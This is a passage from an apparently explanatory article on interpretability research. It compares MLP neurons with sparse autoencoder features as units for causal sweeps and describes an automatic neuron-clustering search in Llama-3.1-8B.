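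This is encouraging for searches without a hypothesis, although Shilov and colleagues took the choice of layer from the earlier work. The ranking also doesn't indicate that the neurons add in base 10, so somebody had to suggest that.

### What if the units on the list are the wrong ones?

The choice of units is the most fundamental assumption in a sweep, because any list of units produces a ranking, and you can't tell from the results that the list was wrong. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often don't explicitly define the basic causal units of a mechanism.

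For several years, the main worry about neurons was that they are the wrong units. Anthropic (2023) argued that they aren't a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. Here is how two neurons could represent three concepts:

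| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read a concept by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that concept's row and adding the results. When only B is present, this gives 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C. If the layer treats negative numbers as zero, only B remains. When B and C are both present, the activations are −1 and 0, and B and C each read as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

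A sweep over these neurons would be misleading. Zeroing neuron 2 when B is present leaves −0.5 and 0, which reads as 0.25 for both B and C. The neuron is important for B but equally important for C, and no neuron is specific to B. The sweep measures every effect correctly but can't isolate the unit the researcher is looking for, which is a direction across both neurons.

### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find such directions. It converts an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

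x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant vector

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few active features. The researcher can then sweep over features instead of neurons. To change feature i from f to f′, the researcher adds (f′ − f)dᵢ to the activation x and reruns the later layers.

This makes the list finite again, but the list depends on the autoencoder, and a different size or training run may give different features. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and the part of x that it misses, the error term, belongs to no feature. Arora and colleagues mention that features can also split, so that one concept becomes several narrower ones, and can absorb one another. For instance, a feature for words that start with "s" might not activate on "snake" because the feature for snakes already covers that word.

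It is also hard to trace how features in one layer produce those in the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. To address this, they used a transcoder, which learns to imitate an MLP's computation using sparse features.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a direction is a single unit. Hewitt trained one vector that pushes a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each push the model towards one task but, when added together, push it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to do this, so ordinary features may have more predictable effects. But the results show that the effect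 of changing a direction at one strength may not predict its effect at another.

### The case for neurons in 2026

An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into a vector that it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of this vector instead of the activations. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B became about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the mixed coordinates lack.

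This closed most of the gap to sparse autoencoders, and relevance patching closed the rest. The comparison used four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", and autoencoders with eight times as many features as the vector has coordinates. Arora and colleagues found further support in two Gemma models. However, agreement is a simple task, and the results might have differed in favour of autoencoders if better ones had been used.

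A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can interpret, though *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are easy to understand. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

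Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then adds related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated patterns. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

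The 90% figure depends heavily on judgement. Cammarata says it changes with how strong an activation must be to count and with what the researcher regards as one thing, and warns against relying on the exact number.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, added interventions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was far more important than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also found some truly polysemantic neurons.

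*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not rule out a neuron adding different concepts on different prompts.

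They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons have some recognisable connection to the fact. The units a sweep lists may therefore be meaningful, but each one's score for a particular fact may be too small to stand out.

*do we need sparsity afterall*, a study of Gemma-2-2B that took about 20 hours, suggests that a causal search can itself make neurons easier to interpret. The study compared activations across prompts for only the neurons whose changes most influenced the output. This often revealed stable roles, such as tracking an entity, that were not visible in the full set of neurons.

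### How strong are the objections?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attracted both praise and criticism. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His estimate could be right even if we know what most neurons respond to, because that doesn't explain how they work together.

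inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. The test asked how many of the strongest neurons a model must keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The figure for the model that Goodfire tested also looks less striking with a different count. The selected experts kept 7.8% of their neurons, but the test left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Including it brings the share to about 18%.

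These numbers measure what the model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. A single behaviour requires much less, and about 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement. The numbers therefore don't rule out small circuits, but they suggest that a short list of neurons is unlikely to explain everything a large model does on a token.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters objects that how interpretable neurons look depends on the prompts. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a neuron with one clear role in ordinary text may do something else. A sweep has the same limitation because it measures effects only on the prompts the researcher supplies.

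The dispute is partly about which part of the model people mean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The argument is that the residual stream needs more compression because it has to carry information for the whole model, while superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors doesn't measure this, but it fits the result of Arora and colleagues. The distinction also matters for older sweeps, because the "neurons" in the GPT-2 study of gender bias were coordinates of the word embeddings and of each layer's output, where superposition is more plausible.

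On present evidence, MLP neurons are a reasonable default for a fine-grained sweep. They are already part of the model, they leave no error term, and on the tasks compared so far they give circuits as small as those made from learned features. Learned features may be more convenient for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

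### Searching without naming the behaviour

All the sweeps so far began with a behaviour that somebody had thought of. Marks and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2025 paper on circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Besides searching for circuits behind chosen behaviours, they built an automatic pipeline that found thousands of circuits along with the behaviours they produce. Shilov and colleagues, who call this a close precedent, did something similar with the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Their search has five steps:

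1. Run the model on each of ten million prompts and take its most likely next token as the answer. Nobody has to name a right answer or write a counterfactual.
2. Estimate each neuron's influence on that answer at the last position, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's log probability and ignoring the sign. This estimates what would happen if the neuron's activation were zero.
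3. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt.
4. Draw a graph that links two neurons if they appear together on unusually many prompts, and use a standard algorithm, Leiden community detection, to divide the graph into closely linked groups.
5. Test each group by intervention on new prompts.

In step 4, "unusually many" has to allow for neurons that are important on nearly every prompt. If two neurons are each among the most important on 1% of the ten million prompts, they will appear together on about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together on 1,400, that is (1,400 − 1,000) / 32 = 12.5 standard deviations above expectation. Shilov and colleagues keep links that are at least 8 standard deviations above expectation. They also remove the 17 neurons that are among the most important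 on more than a fifth of all prompts.

The algorithm also needs a resolution, which determines how tightly linked a group has to be. Higher resolutions give smaller groups. No single setting suited every mechanism, so Shilov and colleagues used six and pooled the results.

A group of MLP neurons explains a prompt if, within the same set of layers, removing the group changes the output, removing the other MLP neurons barely changes it, and removing both together changes it. The always-important neurons stay active in the last two tests.

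Pooling the six resolutions gave 10.3% coverage, while the best single resolution gave 5.7%. When groups were limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, coverage was still 6.7%. The table shows how coverage falls when the same group has to account for more layers at once.

| Layers explained by one group | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 3.3% |

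The random baseline of 3% comes from a separate comparison that built its groups from one million prompts. Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between these groups, keeping each group's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts, and the real ones 9.9%. This baseline is hard to beat because the shuffled groups still contain neurons that often matter, and each prompt has thousands of chances to match a group.

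Groups of the most active neurons, chosen without using gradients, explained only 2.5% to 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Activity alone was therefore a poor guide to which neurons work together, even with ten thousand groups to choose from.

The search found functions that a researcher would be unlikely to put on a list of tasks. For example, two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fraction". After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 0.21, which rises to 0.74 without these neurons. Some groups are also very specific. The group that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an" passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Its neurons are highly redundant, so testing neurons one at a time would probably have missed it.

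Prior assumptions still enter this search at different points. The units are MLP neurons, so the search can't return an attention head. Interventions at the last position miss any mechanism that starts at an earlier word. At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one group, although it may take part in several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues left out the last two layers when they built the graph because the estimated effects there were less concentrated in a few neurons.

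Researchers choose which text to use instead of which behaviour to study. The graph can link two neurons only if they share at least five prompts, so it misses behaviours that hardly ever occur in the data. Shilov and colleagues also added about 470,000 prompts from areas such as computer code, quiz questions and changes of language, to cover behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. They found that the groups of neurons depend on which text they used.

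Describing what the groups do reintroduces human categories. A language model read up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 groups and chose a label from a list the researchers had written. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad. They don't treat the unexplained prompts as evidence that the model under study handles them with many neurons, because the data, the estimates or the grouping could each have caused the search to miss a small mechanism.
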